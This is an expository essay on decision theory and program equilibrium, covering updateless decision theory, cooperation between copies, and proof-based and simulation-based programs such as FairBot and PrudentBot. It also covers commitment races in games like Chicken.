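A comment under Dai's post describes a case that belongs in the bottom left of the table. Two people each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's AI, and neither AI can see the other's code. The commenter suggests that each AI should do whatever its designer would have written in a giant lookup table listing the best output for every input. This is a response rule chosen in advance, and it gets counterfactual mugging right. But the commenter thinks human players can reasonably defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If each designer treats the other's lookup table as fixed, both will write "defect" in the entry for this game.

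### A game in which one copy moves first

The distinction is easier to see when the copies do have something to observe. Suppose they play for the standard payoffs, but a fair coin decides which copy moves first, and the other sees that move before replying. A response rule now has to specify your move if you go first, your reply to cooperation, and your reply to defection.

One possible rule, *reciprocate*, is to cooperate if you move first and otherwise copy the first player's move. If both copies follow it, they always cooperate and get 1 each.

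If the copy keeps that rule, you seem to gain by changing yours to *exploit*, which is "cooperate if you move first, and defect if you move second". When you move first, you both cooperate and you get 1. When you move second, the copy cooperates, you defect, and you get 2. You average 1.5.

If the copy makes the same change, whoever moves first cooperates and whoever moves second defects. Each of you gets −1 when moving first and 2 when moving second, for an average of 0.5, which is half of what you would have got by reciprocating.

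Further changes make things worse as long as each copy holds the other's rule fixed:

| Rule the copy is following | Your best rule | Your average |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | Exploit | 1.5 |
| Exploit | Always defect | 1 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 0 |

Once both copies always defect, neither can do better by changing only its own rule, and each gets 0. They choose complete response rules before the coin toss, so they are already selecting policies. Their mistake, if it is one, is that each treats the other's rule as fixed when choosing its own.

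If the copies choose jointly, they compare only cases in which both follow the same rule. Reciprocating gives them 1 each and exploiting gives them 0.5. No other rule gives more than 1, so they reciprocate.

Treating the copy's choice as correlated with yours isn't always enough to get cooperation either. Suppose you follow ordinary EDT and see that the copy has moved first and cooperated. You already know its move, so your reply gives you no further evidence about it. You get 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so you defect. A copy that moves first can foresee this, so it defects too. Two EDT agents therefore get 1 each if they move at the same time, but nothing if one moves first.

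UDT 1.0 works in this game, even though it chooses one action at a time, because it evaluates each action from the standpoint before the toss, which EDT does not do. If you expect to cooperate when you move first, replying to cooperation with cooperation raises the average from 0.5 to 1, because the same output also determines how your copy replies to you.

Here the copies observe only moves. They would have more rules to choose from if they could observe each other's source code, as players do in program equilibrium.

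### Where UDT's cooperation comes from

UDT gets cooperation from the condition inside its expectation. Let u(π, k) be your payoff if you follow rule π and the copy follows rule k. Under UDT 1.1, the value of π is

Σₖ p(k | π) × u(π, k)

and under updateless CDT it is

Σₖ p(k) × u(π, k)

The two formulas use the same rules and payoffs but weight the copy's possible rules differently. Under UDT, the weights depend on which rule you are considering. An exact copy follows the same rule as you with probability 1, so reciprocating is worth 1 and exploiting is worth 0.5. An updateless CDT agent keeps the same beliefs about its copy whichever rule it considers. If it is sure the copy will reciprocate, it values reciprocating at 1 and exploiting at 1.5.

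The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose it follows your rule with probability m, and otherwise follows the other of these two rules. If you reciprocate and the copy exploits, you average 0. Reciprocating is then worth m and exploiting is worth 1.5 − m, so reciprocating is better when m is above 3/4, the same threshold as when both players move at once.

The formula can't make copies cooperate unless the agent knows how its choice is connected to the copy's. Dai explains the connection through logical consequences. If another program always returns the same output as S, then choosing S's output also settles the other program's output. But the agent has to recognise that the programs are equivalent. If it doesn't, its estimate of p(k | π) may equal p(k), in which case UDT will recommend defecting, as updateless CDT does.

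Dai leaves estimating the consequences of each output to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and says that how to handle mathematical uncertainty is an open problem. McAllister's restatement also takes the subroutine as given. UDT therefore gives a way to use a connection between copies once you have found it, but not a way to find it.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that searches for a proof of the connection. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its available rules, looking for a proof that if its program chooses that rule, that outcome follows. It adopts the first rule for which it finds such a proof.

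Suppose the agent plays against an exact copy of itself, with simultaneous moves and the standard payoffs. It first searches for a way to get 2. Neither cooperating nor defecting achieves this, because the same program determines both players' actions. The agent then searches for a way to get 1. It can prove that if its program cooperates, both players cooperate and it gets 1, so it cooperates.

No real program could carry out this version's search, because it would have to determine when no proof exists. This version also doesn't work well when outcomes depend on chance, and it can produce absurd recommendations about programs whose behaviour is too easy to predict. Suppose a program always chooses Low, although High would have yielded 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. You can prove that it doesn't choose Medium. In standard logic, a false supposition implies anything, so you can also prove that *if*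 it chooses Medium, it gets 3. The search may then recommend Medium.

Soares and Fallenstein report that this problem doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice. If the procedure proved that it wouldn't choose some rule, and then chose that rule because of the proof, it would contradict the proof. This protects an agent reasoning about itself, but it doesn't explain in general what would have happened if a program had returned a different output.

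### Would an updateless agent want to change itself?

A CDT agent that expects to meet future copies has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would have no such reason. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it over time.

They first prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a response rule that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a rule's value depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any rule that includes self-modification, some other rule produces the same outward behaviour without it, perhaps by having a robot pretend to rewire itself and then act as the rewired robot would have. Under the fairness assumption, both rules have the same value, so the self-modifying rule can't be strictly better.

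Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent makes every decision in one huge calculation and never really has to trust its later self. They think a useful theorem should allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what it will do later. UDT 1.0 fits this better, because it leaves each choice until the observation arrives. But a UDT 1.0 agent might fail to coordinate with itself, as with the red and green buttons, and would then have a reason to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

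Demski and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, for UDT 1.0, on the assumption that no such coordination failures occur. A third theorem replaces that assumption with more detailed ones. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation and can't force further modifications. The agent must know that its later choices will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what they will be. It must also expect its later choice to be at least as valuable as the best choice it can now identify. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their results mathematical sketches and regard the restrictions on self-modification as severe.

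These theorems help answer the complaint that CDT recommends abandoning CDT, but they don't explain why copies should cooperate. The proof for UDT 1.1 needs only the fairness assumption, which is that rules with the same outward behaviour have the same value. The proof still works if you keep this assumption but calculate the value while holding the copy's rule fixed. An updateless CDT agent would then also have no reason to modify itself, but it would still defect against its copy.

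## How can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

The copies discussed so far could observe at most each other's moves. If they could also observe each other's response rules, each could adopt a rule of cooperating only if the other was disposed to cooperate too. David Gauthier proposed something like this for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people who share that disposition and defects against everyone else. A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever is best for itself given what others do, so it always defects in a prisoner's dilemma.

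If everyone's disposition were plain to see, two constrained maximisers would get 1 each and a straightforward maximiser would get 0 from everybody. Gauthier thinks people are only "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability a, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability f, and otherwise they both defect. If a share r of the population is constrained, then with the standard payoffs a constrained maximiser averages ra − (1 − r)f and a straightforward one averages 2rf. Being constrained pays better when

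a/f > 1 + 1/r

Recognition has to be more than three times as likely as deception if half the population is constrained, and about twice as likely if nearly everyone is.

This gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to become a constrained maximiser, because other people respond to the disposition. But it is unclear what two constrained maximisers do when they meet, because each cooperates if the other will, which is consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting. To settle this, you have to specify exactly how each one works out what the other will do, which is possible if they are computer programs.

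### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects, and the players get the standard payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with first showing that this allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) rediscovered the solution, and Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium". Binmore had also considered players who exchange descriptions of themselves as computing machines, but still thought cooperation was irrational.

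Programs that can read each other's code still need to make their cooperation conditional. As with a visible commitment, the best reply to a program that always cooperates is to defect.

### Cooperating only with an exact match

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each used a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, they get 1 each. If you submit anything else, the texts differ, so the other program defects and you get 0 if yours defects or −1 if it cooperates. Either way you get less than 1, so the pair is an equilibrium.

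The program needs access to its own source code. You can supply the code as an input, or the program can reconstruct it using a standard programming trick called quining. The program doesn't have to predict anything, so it avoids the constrained maximisers' problem of each waiting on the other.

Its weakness is that any difference in the text makes it defect. If you type an extra space, or write "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", your program and the original will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. You could give it a list of other programs to cooperate with, but you would have to decide in advance which ones deserve cooperation.

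Looser textual tests are easy to cheat. In *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched each other's code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembered it, the winner contained the words they were looking for but defected anyway.

### Cooperating after a proof

A program can rely less on the exact text of the other program's code if it reasons about what that code does. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs by encoding them as numbers.

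FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. So against FairBot, your program gets at most 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can do better by switching to a different program.

It isn't obvious that the two programs will cooperate. Each waits for a proof that the other will, so you might expect both searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, none of whom initially had both a correct answer and a valid argument for it.

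In fact the FairBots cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write □P for "Peano arithmetic proves P". The theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb's theorem implies that arithmetic can prove this only when it can also prove P. If P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that arithmetic is consistent. So if arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

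To prove Löb's theorem, assume that arithmetic proves □P → P and reason as follows:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P", or □L → P. Gödel's method of self-reference guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose L has a proof. Then □L → P has one too. So does □L, because arithmetic can verify any particular proof. Putting these together gives a proof of P.
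3. Arithmetic can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves □L → □P.
4. It also proves □P → P, by assumption, and therefore proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so arithmetic proves L, and hence □L.
6. From □L and □L → P, it proves P.

Take two FairBots whose source code may differ. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

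1. The second FairBot cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately.
3. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3 by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".
5. Each search therefore finds a proof that the other FairBot cooperates, and they both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on cooperation paying better. If you swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot, you get a program that defects if it can prove the other will defect, and cooperates otherwise. By the same proof, two of these programs defect against each other, even though the program looks more generous than FairBot. Filan compares the search to a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the programmer should make it look for the good outcome.

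### Proofs of limited length

Because no general method can decide whether a statement has a proof, nobody could actually run FairBot as described. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to k characters. Critch proves a corresponding version of Löb's theorem, in which p(k) is a statement about the number k and f is a computable function that grows fast enough:

Suppose the system proves that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

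For a proof system designed to make proofs easy to check, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. Let p(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate, and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The two programs therefore cooperate for all large enough k.

The proof fits within the length limit k when k is large enough, because a single proof covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular value only requires writing that number down, which takes about log k characters, and k grows much faster than log k. If the limit is too small, both searches fail and both programs defect. The two programs can have different limits, provided that both are large and each program allows some extra length for the other's code.

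### Which statement should the program try to prove?

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 1 when it could have got 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against programs that always cooperate, but still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

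It isn't clear that you should always exploit an unconditional cooperator. The person who submitted it might have picked it at random from several programs, some of which simulate how you treat an unconditional cooperator and defect if you exploit it. In that case you may do better to cooperate. Oesterheld agrees, though, that you wouldn't want to cooperate with a rock that happened to have "cooperate" written on it.

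Another variant of FairBot searches for a proof that *if* it cooperates, the other program will too. Against an identical program the proof is trivial, because the two halves of the statement are the same claim. This resembles joint choice, but relying on statements of the form "if I cooperate, then…" can backfire. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Once its search limit is large enough, the program defects against everyone, even programs that always cooperate. If it found a proof, it would defect, which would make the statement true because the "if" part was false. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. Soares and Fallenstein's search for the best provable outcome could go wrong for a similar reason.

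### Simulating the other program

You could instead have your program run the other one and copy what it does. This works if the other program doesn't run yours. But if both players submit this program, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this by adding a small chance of cooperating straight away:

1. With probability e, cooperate without looking at the other program.
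2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do what it does.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has probability e of being the last. The last one cooperates, the one that ran it copies that, and so on back to the original programs, so both are certain to cooperate. This may take a while, since with e at 0.01 each program starts a chain of 99 simulations on average. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of this work.

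Now suppose you submit a program that cooperates with probability p against this one. The simulation program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. Your payoff is twice that probability minus your own probability of cooperating:

2[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 2e + p(1 − 2e)

If e is below 1/2, this rises with p, so you should always cooperate, which gets you 1, whereas always defecting gets you only 2e. At e = 1/2 you are indifferent, and above that you should defect.

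Oesterheld compares the simulation program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Both are slightly exploitable. Against the simulation program, a program that always defects averages 2e, while the simulation program averages −e. FairBot loses nothing to a defector, but it has to prove something about the other program, whereas the simulation program only has to run it. Such a proof may be impossible if the other program is a large neural network.

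### Why does unilateral evaluation favour cooperation here?

This table gives your payoff for three programs you might submit, holding the other player's program fixed:

| Other player's program | You submit the same program | You submit it with an extra space | You submit "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
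| FairBot, with a large enough limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulation program | 1 | 1 | 2e |

In the last three rows, a follower of CDT has an ordinary causal reason not to submit "always defect", because the other program reads the submission and reacts to it. Even when the other player's program is fixed, its action still depends on what the follower submits.

As before, cooperating is better if it raises the other player's probability of cooperating by more than 1/2. The simulation program cooperates with probability 1 if your program always cooperates and with probability e if yours always defects. The increase is therefore 1 − e, which is more than 1/2 exactly when e is less than 1/2. Against the other two conditional programs, the increase is 1. You don't need to believe that your choice is evidence about the other player's, because the programs create the increase.

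Silent copies have no such connection. Although they are identical, neither observes the other's rule, so neither can react if the other's rule changes. If you hold a silent copy's program fixed, you also hold its action fixed, and unilateral evaluation recommends defection. Players in a program game don't have to be alike. The exact-match program cooperates with copies of itself because it follows a textual test that its author wrote, not because it reasons superrationally. Two strangers who both follow CDT could each have good reason to submit it.

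The players have to evaluate the programs before the programs read each other. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers that are about to print their answers at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so in purely causal terms each FairBot would gain 1 by printing "defect". But each has already proved from the other's code what the other will print. If one FairBot's code allowed a last-minute switch to defection, that proof wouldn't exist, and the other FairBot would defect too. Critch concludes that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

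A CDT agent that chooses its code in advance can therefore get a payoff of 1. If it waits to decide until it has to print its output, it will defect, and a FairBot that has read its code will defect too. Like the agent that rewrites itself at 7am, it has to choose before information about its code gets out.

Each player must also be unable to swap its program after the other has read it. Oesterheld thinks this could be realistic for AI systems, since a charity could publish the code that decides how it distributes its money. Institutions are a looser example, since outsiders can read a government's laws and stated policies, such as a refusal to negotiate with terrorists.

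### Do different cooperative programs work together?

Players who all want to cooperate may still choose different methods. Oesterheld considers FairBot, PrudentBot, the simulation program, and the variant that tries to prove "if I cooperate, you will too". Every pair of these can cooperate in equilibrium, given suitable settings, but none of them cooperates with the exact-match program.

A short proof shows that FairBot and the simulation program cooperate with each other. Let F mean that FairBot cooperates and S that the simulation program does. FairBot cooperates if S has a proof, so □S → F. If FairBot cooperates, the simulation program does too, whether it copies FairBot or cooperates immediately, so F → S. Together these give □S → S. By Löb's theorem, S is then provable, so FairBot finds a proof of S and cooperates.

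PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against an unconditional defector. The simulation program cooperates with such a defector with probability e, so PrudentBot needs an adjustment. Oesterheld's version requires only that the other program defect against an unconditional defector with at least some probability θ. This version can cooperate with the simulation program if θ is at most 1 − e, but defects if θ is higher.

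Other pairs of programs fail to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues call the version of FairBot with a limited search DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the same program with the two actions swapped. What happens when the two play each other had been an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues show that in their proof system DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever search limit they share. With the standard payoffs, DupocBot gets 2 and CupodBot gets −1.

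The argument uses the symmetry between the programs. The proof system treats the labels "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in both programs therefore reverses both actions. It also turns each program into the other, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will, so it can't be the only one that cooperates. CupodBot therefore cooperates and DupocBot defects.

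Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. They also found that limited searches cause difficulties for PrudentBot. To prove that another proof-searching program defects against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to prove that the other program's search fails. Barasz and colleagues use stronger axioms for this step. When both searches have the same limit, a proof that the other search fails may be too long to find. Duclaux and colleagues show that two limited PrudentBots cooperate if short enough proofs exist and otherwise defect. Whether such proofs exist depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no short contradictions.

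### Which outcomes can be equilibria?

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the program game. If the other player submits "always defect", every program you could submit gets 0 or less, so you can't do better than submitting "always defect" yourself. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if two actions form a Nash equilibrium in the original game, programs that always take those actions form an equilibrium of the program game.

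A set of eight programs shows how varied the equilibria can be when the payoffs are 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. In some equilibria the players always cooperate, and in others they always defect. In another, each player chooses randomly among three programs, and both cooperate 11/18 of the time. Visible code therefore makes cooperation possible, but two players who both want it may still fail to reach it.

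Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem that characterises the possible payoffs. A combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by randomising independently and each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimise that player's payoff. In the standard game that minimum is 0, since the worst the other player can do to you is defect.

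Any pair of cooperation probabilities that gives both players 0 or more can therefore be an equilibrium. For instance, you might always cooperate while the other player cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives you 0.2 and them 1.4. The programs can enforce this by defecting unless the other program's text matches a specified text. You would rather have the even split, but if you submit any other program you get at most 0. An equilibrium in which you always cooperate and the other player always defects is impossible, because you would get −1 and could do better by defecting.

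Tennenholtz's theorem covers programs without loops. Fortnow (2008) extends the approach to general computation by reducing the players' payoffs according to how long their programs take to run.

These theorems have little bearing on programs that don't compare text. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how much of Tennenholtz's result simulation can reproduce. The original simulation program doesn't extend well to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, it starts 2 − 2e simulations on average. When e is below 1/2, this average is more than one, so the number of simulations tends to keep growing.

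Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always help. In one of their examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, they get 6 each. If only player 2 defects, player 2 gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes by taking 3. Defecting becomes unprofitable for player 2 only if player 3 punishes too, by defecting, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

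Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place. It then simulates all the programs in those earlier rounds to see which defected first, giving them shortened versions of the sequence so that the simulation ends. These programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than they could guarantee themselves.

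Without it, simulation can still produce full cooperation in the three-player example, but it can't reproduce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. Exactly which ones it can reproduce is an open question.

### Simulating the whole game

In the program game, only the people who submit programs choose strategically. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead considers agents that choose for themselves after watching a simulation of both of them playing.

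One simulation isn't enough to make the agents cooperate if the simulated agents don't see a simulation of their own. The real agents can then tell they are real because they have seen a simulation, and they know that nothing they do now can affect the other agent's choice. Both therefore defect, whatever the simulation showed.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, there is a small probability s that the device refuses to run another simulation. An agent that has watched some simulations can no longer tell whether it is real or part of somebody else's simulation. They prove that this setup is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, where cooperation can be an equilibrium.

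Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in one of the simulations below them, in which case they defect. However many simulations an agent has seen, its choice is the real one with probability s. If the choice is real, defecting gets the agent 2 instead of 1. Otherwise, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so the real agent gets 0 instead of 1. Defecting is therefore worth 2s, compared with 1 for cooperating, so the agents cooperate if s is below 1/2, the same threshold as for the simulation program. If s is 1%, defecting is worth only 0.02.

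An agent can also extort the other by threatening to defect. For example, it could demand that the other be the only one to cooperate whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

### What if the programs see only part of each other's code?

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that each receive a set of probabilities for which program the other might be, instead of the other's code. At one extreme, this information identifies the other program exactly, as in the ordinary program game. At the other, every program looks the same, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game. Silent copies are like programs at this second extreme in that they can't react to each other, even if they know they are copies.

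Partial information doesn't help if you can change what your program does without changing what the other program sees. If the other program cooperates with yours, you could replace yours with one that looks the same to it but defects. The other program would still cooperate, so you would gain 1. The paper proves that if both players can always make such a replacement, the only outcomes possible without randomising over programs are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

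If the other program only tests yours on certain inputs, without reading its code, you can submit one that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. The tests deter this only if your program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

At intermediate levels of transparency, whether the programs can cooperate depends on how cautious they are. Each program has a threshold between 0 and 1, and it cooperates only if the probability that it is facing a program it would cooperate with is at least that high. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the available information removes. With the same eight programs and payoffs as before, when the information reflects how similarly the programs behave, an equilibrium with full cooperation requires transparency of at least 0.14 for a threshold of 0.5 and at least 0.48 for a threshold of 0.8.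 When the information reflects how similar their code is, a threshold of 0.5 requires only 0.07.

These figures depend on the paper's choice of programs and on the assumption that limited searches can't find the disputed proofs about other searches failing. At a threshold of 1, each program must be certain before it cooperates, so full cooperation requires complete transparency with either kind of information.

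## What happens when each copy tries to commit before the other?

Programs that read each other's code can enforce uneven splits as well as even ones, so an agent whose commitment others will see has a reason to ask for more than half. Suppose your opponent will see your commitment and then choose whatever gives it the highest payoff. If you promise to cooperate if it cooperates, you will each get 1. You would do better to promise that you will cooperate with some probability p less than 1 if it cooperates, and defect if it defects.

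Your opponent now expects 2p − 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates whenever p is above 1/2. You then expect 2 − p. With p at 0.51, you expect 1.49 and your opponent expects 0.02.

Now suppose the opponent is your copy, and it has made the same promise to you. Let x be your probability of cooperating and y the copy's. Your promise makes x equal to py, and the copy's promise makes y equal to px. Together these give x = p²x. If p is below 1, x must be 0, and so must y, so you both defect and each get 0.

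You chose p and the copy chose its own promise, each of you assuming that the other would react. Either promise would have worked on a follower, but both failed because neither of you was reacting to the other's promise.

With p at 1, the equations say only that x equals y, which leaves the outcome open, as it was for two constrained maximisers. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), Kalai and colleagues proposed conditional commitments of this kind in 2010, and the fair version can make mutual cooperation a stable equilibrium. The players still need something to start them off, such as the simulation program's small chance e of cooperating straight away. If you add this to the promise, two copies each cooperate with probability e/(1 − p(1 − e)), which is also what each of them gets. With e at 0.01, the results are:

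| p | You get from a follower | The follower gets | Two copies with this promise get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 each |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 each |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 each |
| 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.02 | 0.02 each |

Even a promise that would gain you only 0.01 from a follower costs two copies half their payoff.

Something similar can happen when people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) describes Press and Dyson's discovery that a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs by reacting only to the previous round. You could use this to ensure that you average three times as much as the other player. But if you both did this, you would both have to average 0.

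*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) distinguishes collective action problems, where everyone agrees on a better outcome but can't reach it, from bargaining problems, where people disagree about which good outcome to aim for. The prisoner's dilemma is usually a collective action problem. Once the players can promise any p, it becomes a bargaining problem as well. Every p between 1/2 and 1 gives an outcome that neither player can improve on without hurting the other, and the players disagree about which is best.

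### Acting as if you moved first

To exploit a follower in the prisoner's dilemma, you need a conditional promise, because defecting is the best reply to any unconditional one. In Chicken, an unconditional commitment is enough. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Lowering the payoff for mutual defection from 0 to −10 turns the standard payoffs into a game of Chicken:

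| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **You go straight** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver is certain to go straight, you would rather swerve and lose 1 than crash and lose 10. So you can win by throwing out your steering wheel where the other driver can see you do it. If you both throw out your wheels at the same moment, you both lose 10.

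Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, discusses the general rule behind such plans, which is to rate each strategy by how well it would do if your opponent foresaw it and gave the best reply. Going straight then scores 2, because the best reply is to swerve, and swerving scores −1, because the best reply is to go straight. Two drivers who follow this rule both go straight and crash. Gibbard calls the rule "silly", since it has you act as if you were choosing first when you aren't. The same mistake leads to the exploitative promise, which scores 1.49 against its best reply, while the fair promise scores only 1.

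Game theorists normally require only that your strategy be part of a Nash equilibrium. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, so this requirement doesn't determine which driver should swerve, a difficulty known as the problem of equilibrium selection.

### Updateless agents and commitment races

Updateless agents seem to have an advantage in Chicken. An agent that responds to what it learns will swerve once it works out that an updateless agent will go straight. The updateless agent can also refuse in advance to give in to bullies, which removes their reason to bully it.

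Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this advantage disappears when two updateless agents meet. Each chooses its response rule without looking at what the other chose. Demski compares this to writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking, which is a bad way to coordinate. Agents that follow other theories may also have to choose at the same time, but they can use what they learned from earlier games to guess what the other player will do.

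Each agent would like to move first, or at least to have the option, and to know how the other will respond to each choice it could make. They can't both have this. Gibbard gives the example of two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two players clap, jump and land on one foot. One robot tries to land on the same foot as the other, which tries to avoid being matched. They can read each other's programs, and neither can randomise. If each could predict the other in time, one would match and the other would avoid being matched, which is impossible. So at least one of them must fail to predict the other, even though it can see all the code.

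Trying to decide before each other puts the agents in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Deciding earlier also makes each decision worse, because the agent has less time to compare all its possible response rules.

UDT doesn't determine which equilibrium the two agents will reach. Each agent chooses the best rule given its starting beliefs, and those beliefs might lead both agents to cooperate, both to defect, or both to drive into each other. A commenter on Demski's post adds that when a game has several equilibria, no strategy is best against everyone, because the right choice depends on which equilibrium the other player is aiming for. Research on program equilibrium doesn't help much here because, as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out, it has mostly focused on the equilibria themselves, not on players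 who fail to coordinate on one.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) names this kind of contest. Kokotajlo considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how the available options came about. Such an agent will threaten you if it expects you to give in, and will give in to threats it believes. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can get much more.

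Committing "first" here means committing before learning much about the other agent, regardless of clock time. An agent gives in to the commitments it already knows about when it chooses, so it can gain an advantage by committing before it learns much. Even a powerful mind can lose this way. In an exchange about Chicken in the comments on Demski's post, Wei Dai argues that if you faced a program that could prove what you were going to do, you should go straight, because the program would prove it and swerve.

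Kokotajlo worries that agents will commit before they have thought enough. Two AI systems might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One might use Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they met years later, each would conclude that the other was demanding too much, and they would fight.

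Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may fail to make better commitments even if they see this problem coming. They would all benefit if everybody waited and learned more, but each has a reason to commit sooner. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem.

This complicates Schmied's advice to make the "great commitment" as soon as possible. Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a lot of commitments at once, and recalls resolving to do it on first learning of the idea. Kokotajlo is now glad the resolution wasn't binding.

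One answer is that an updateless agent can wait until a decision comes up, instead of committing early, and then do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments made in ignorance of some obvious alternative, such as a second definition of fairness. But if both agents still refuse to let their choices depend on each other's demands, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken.

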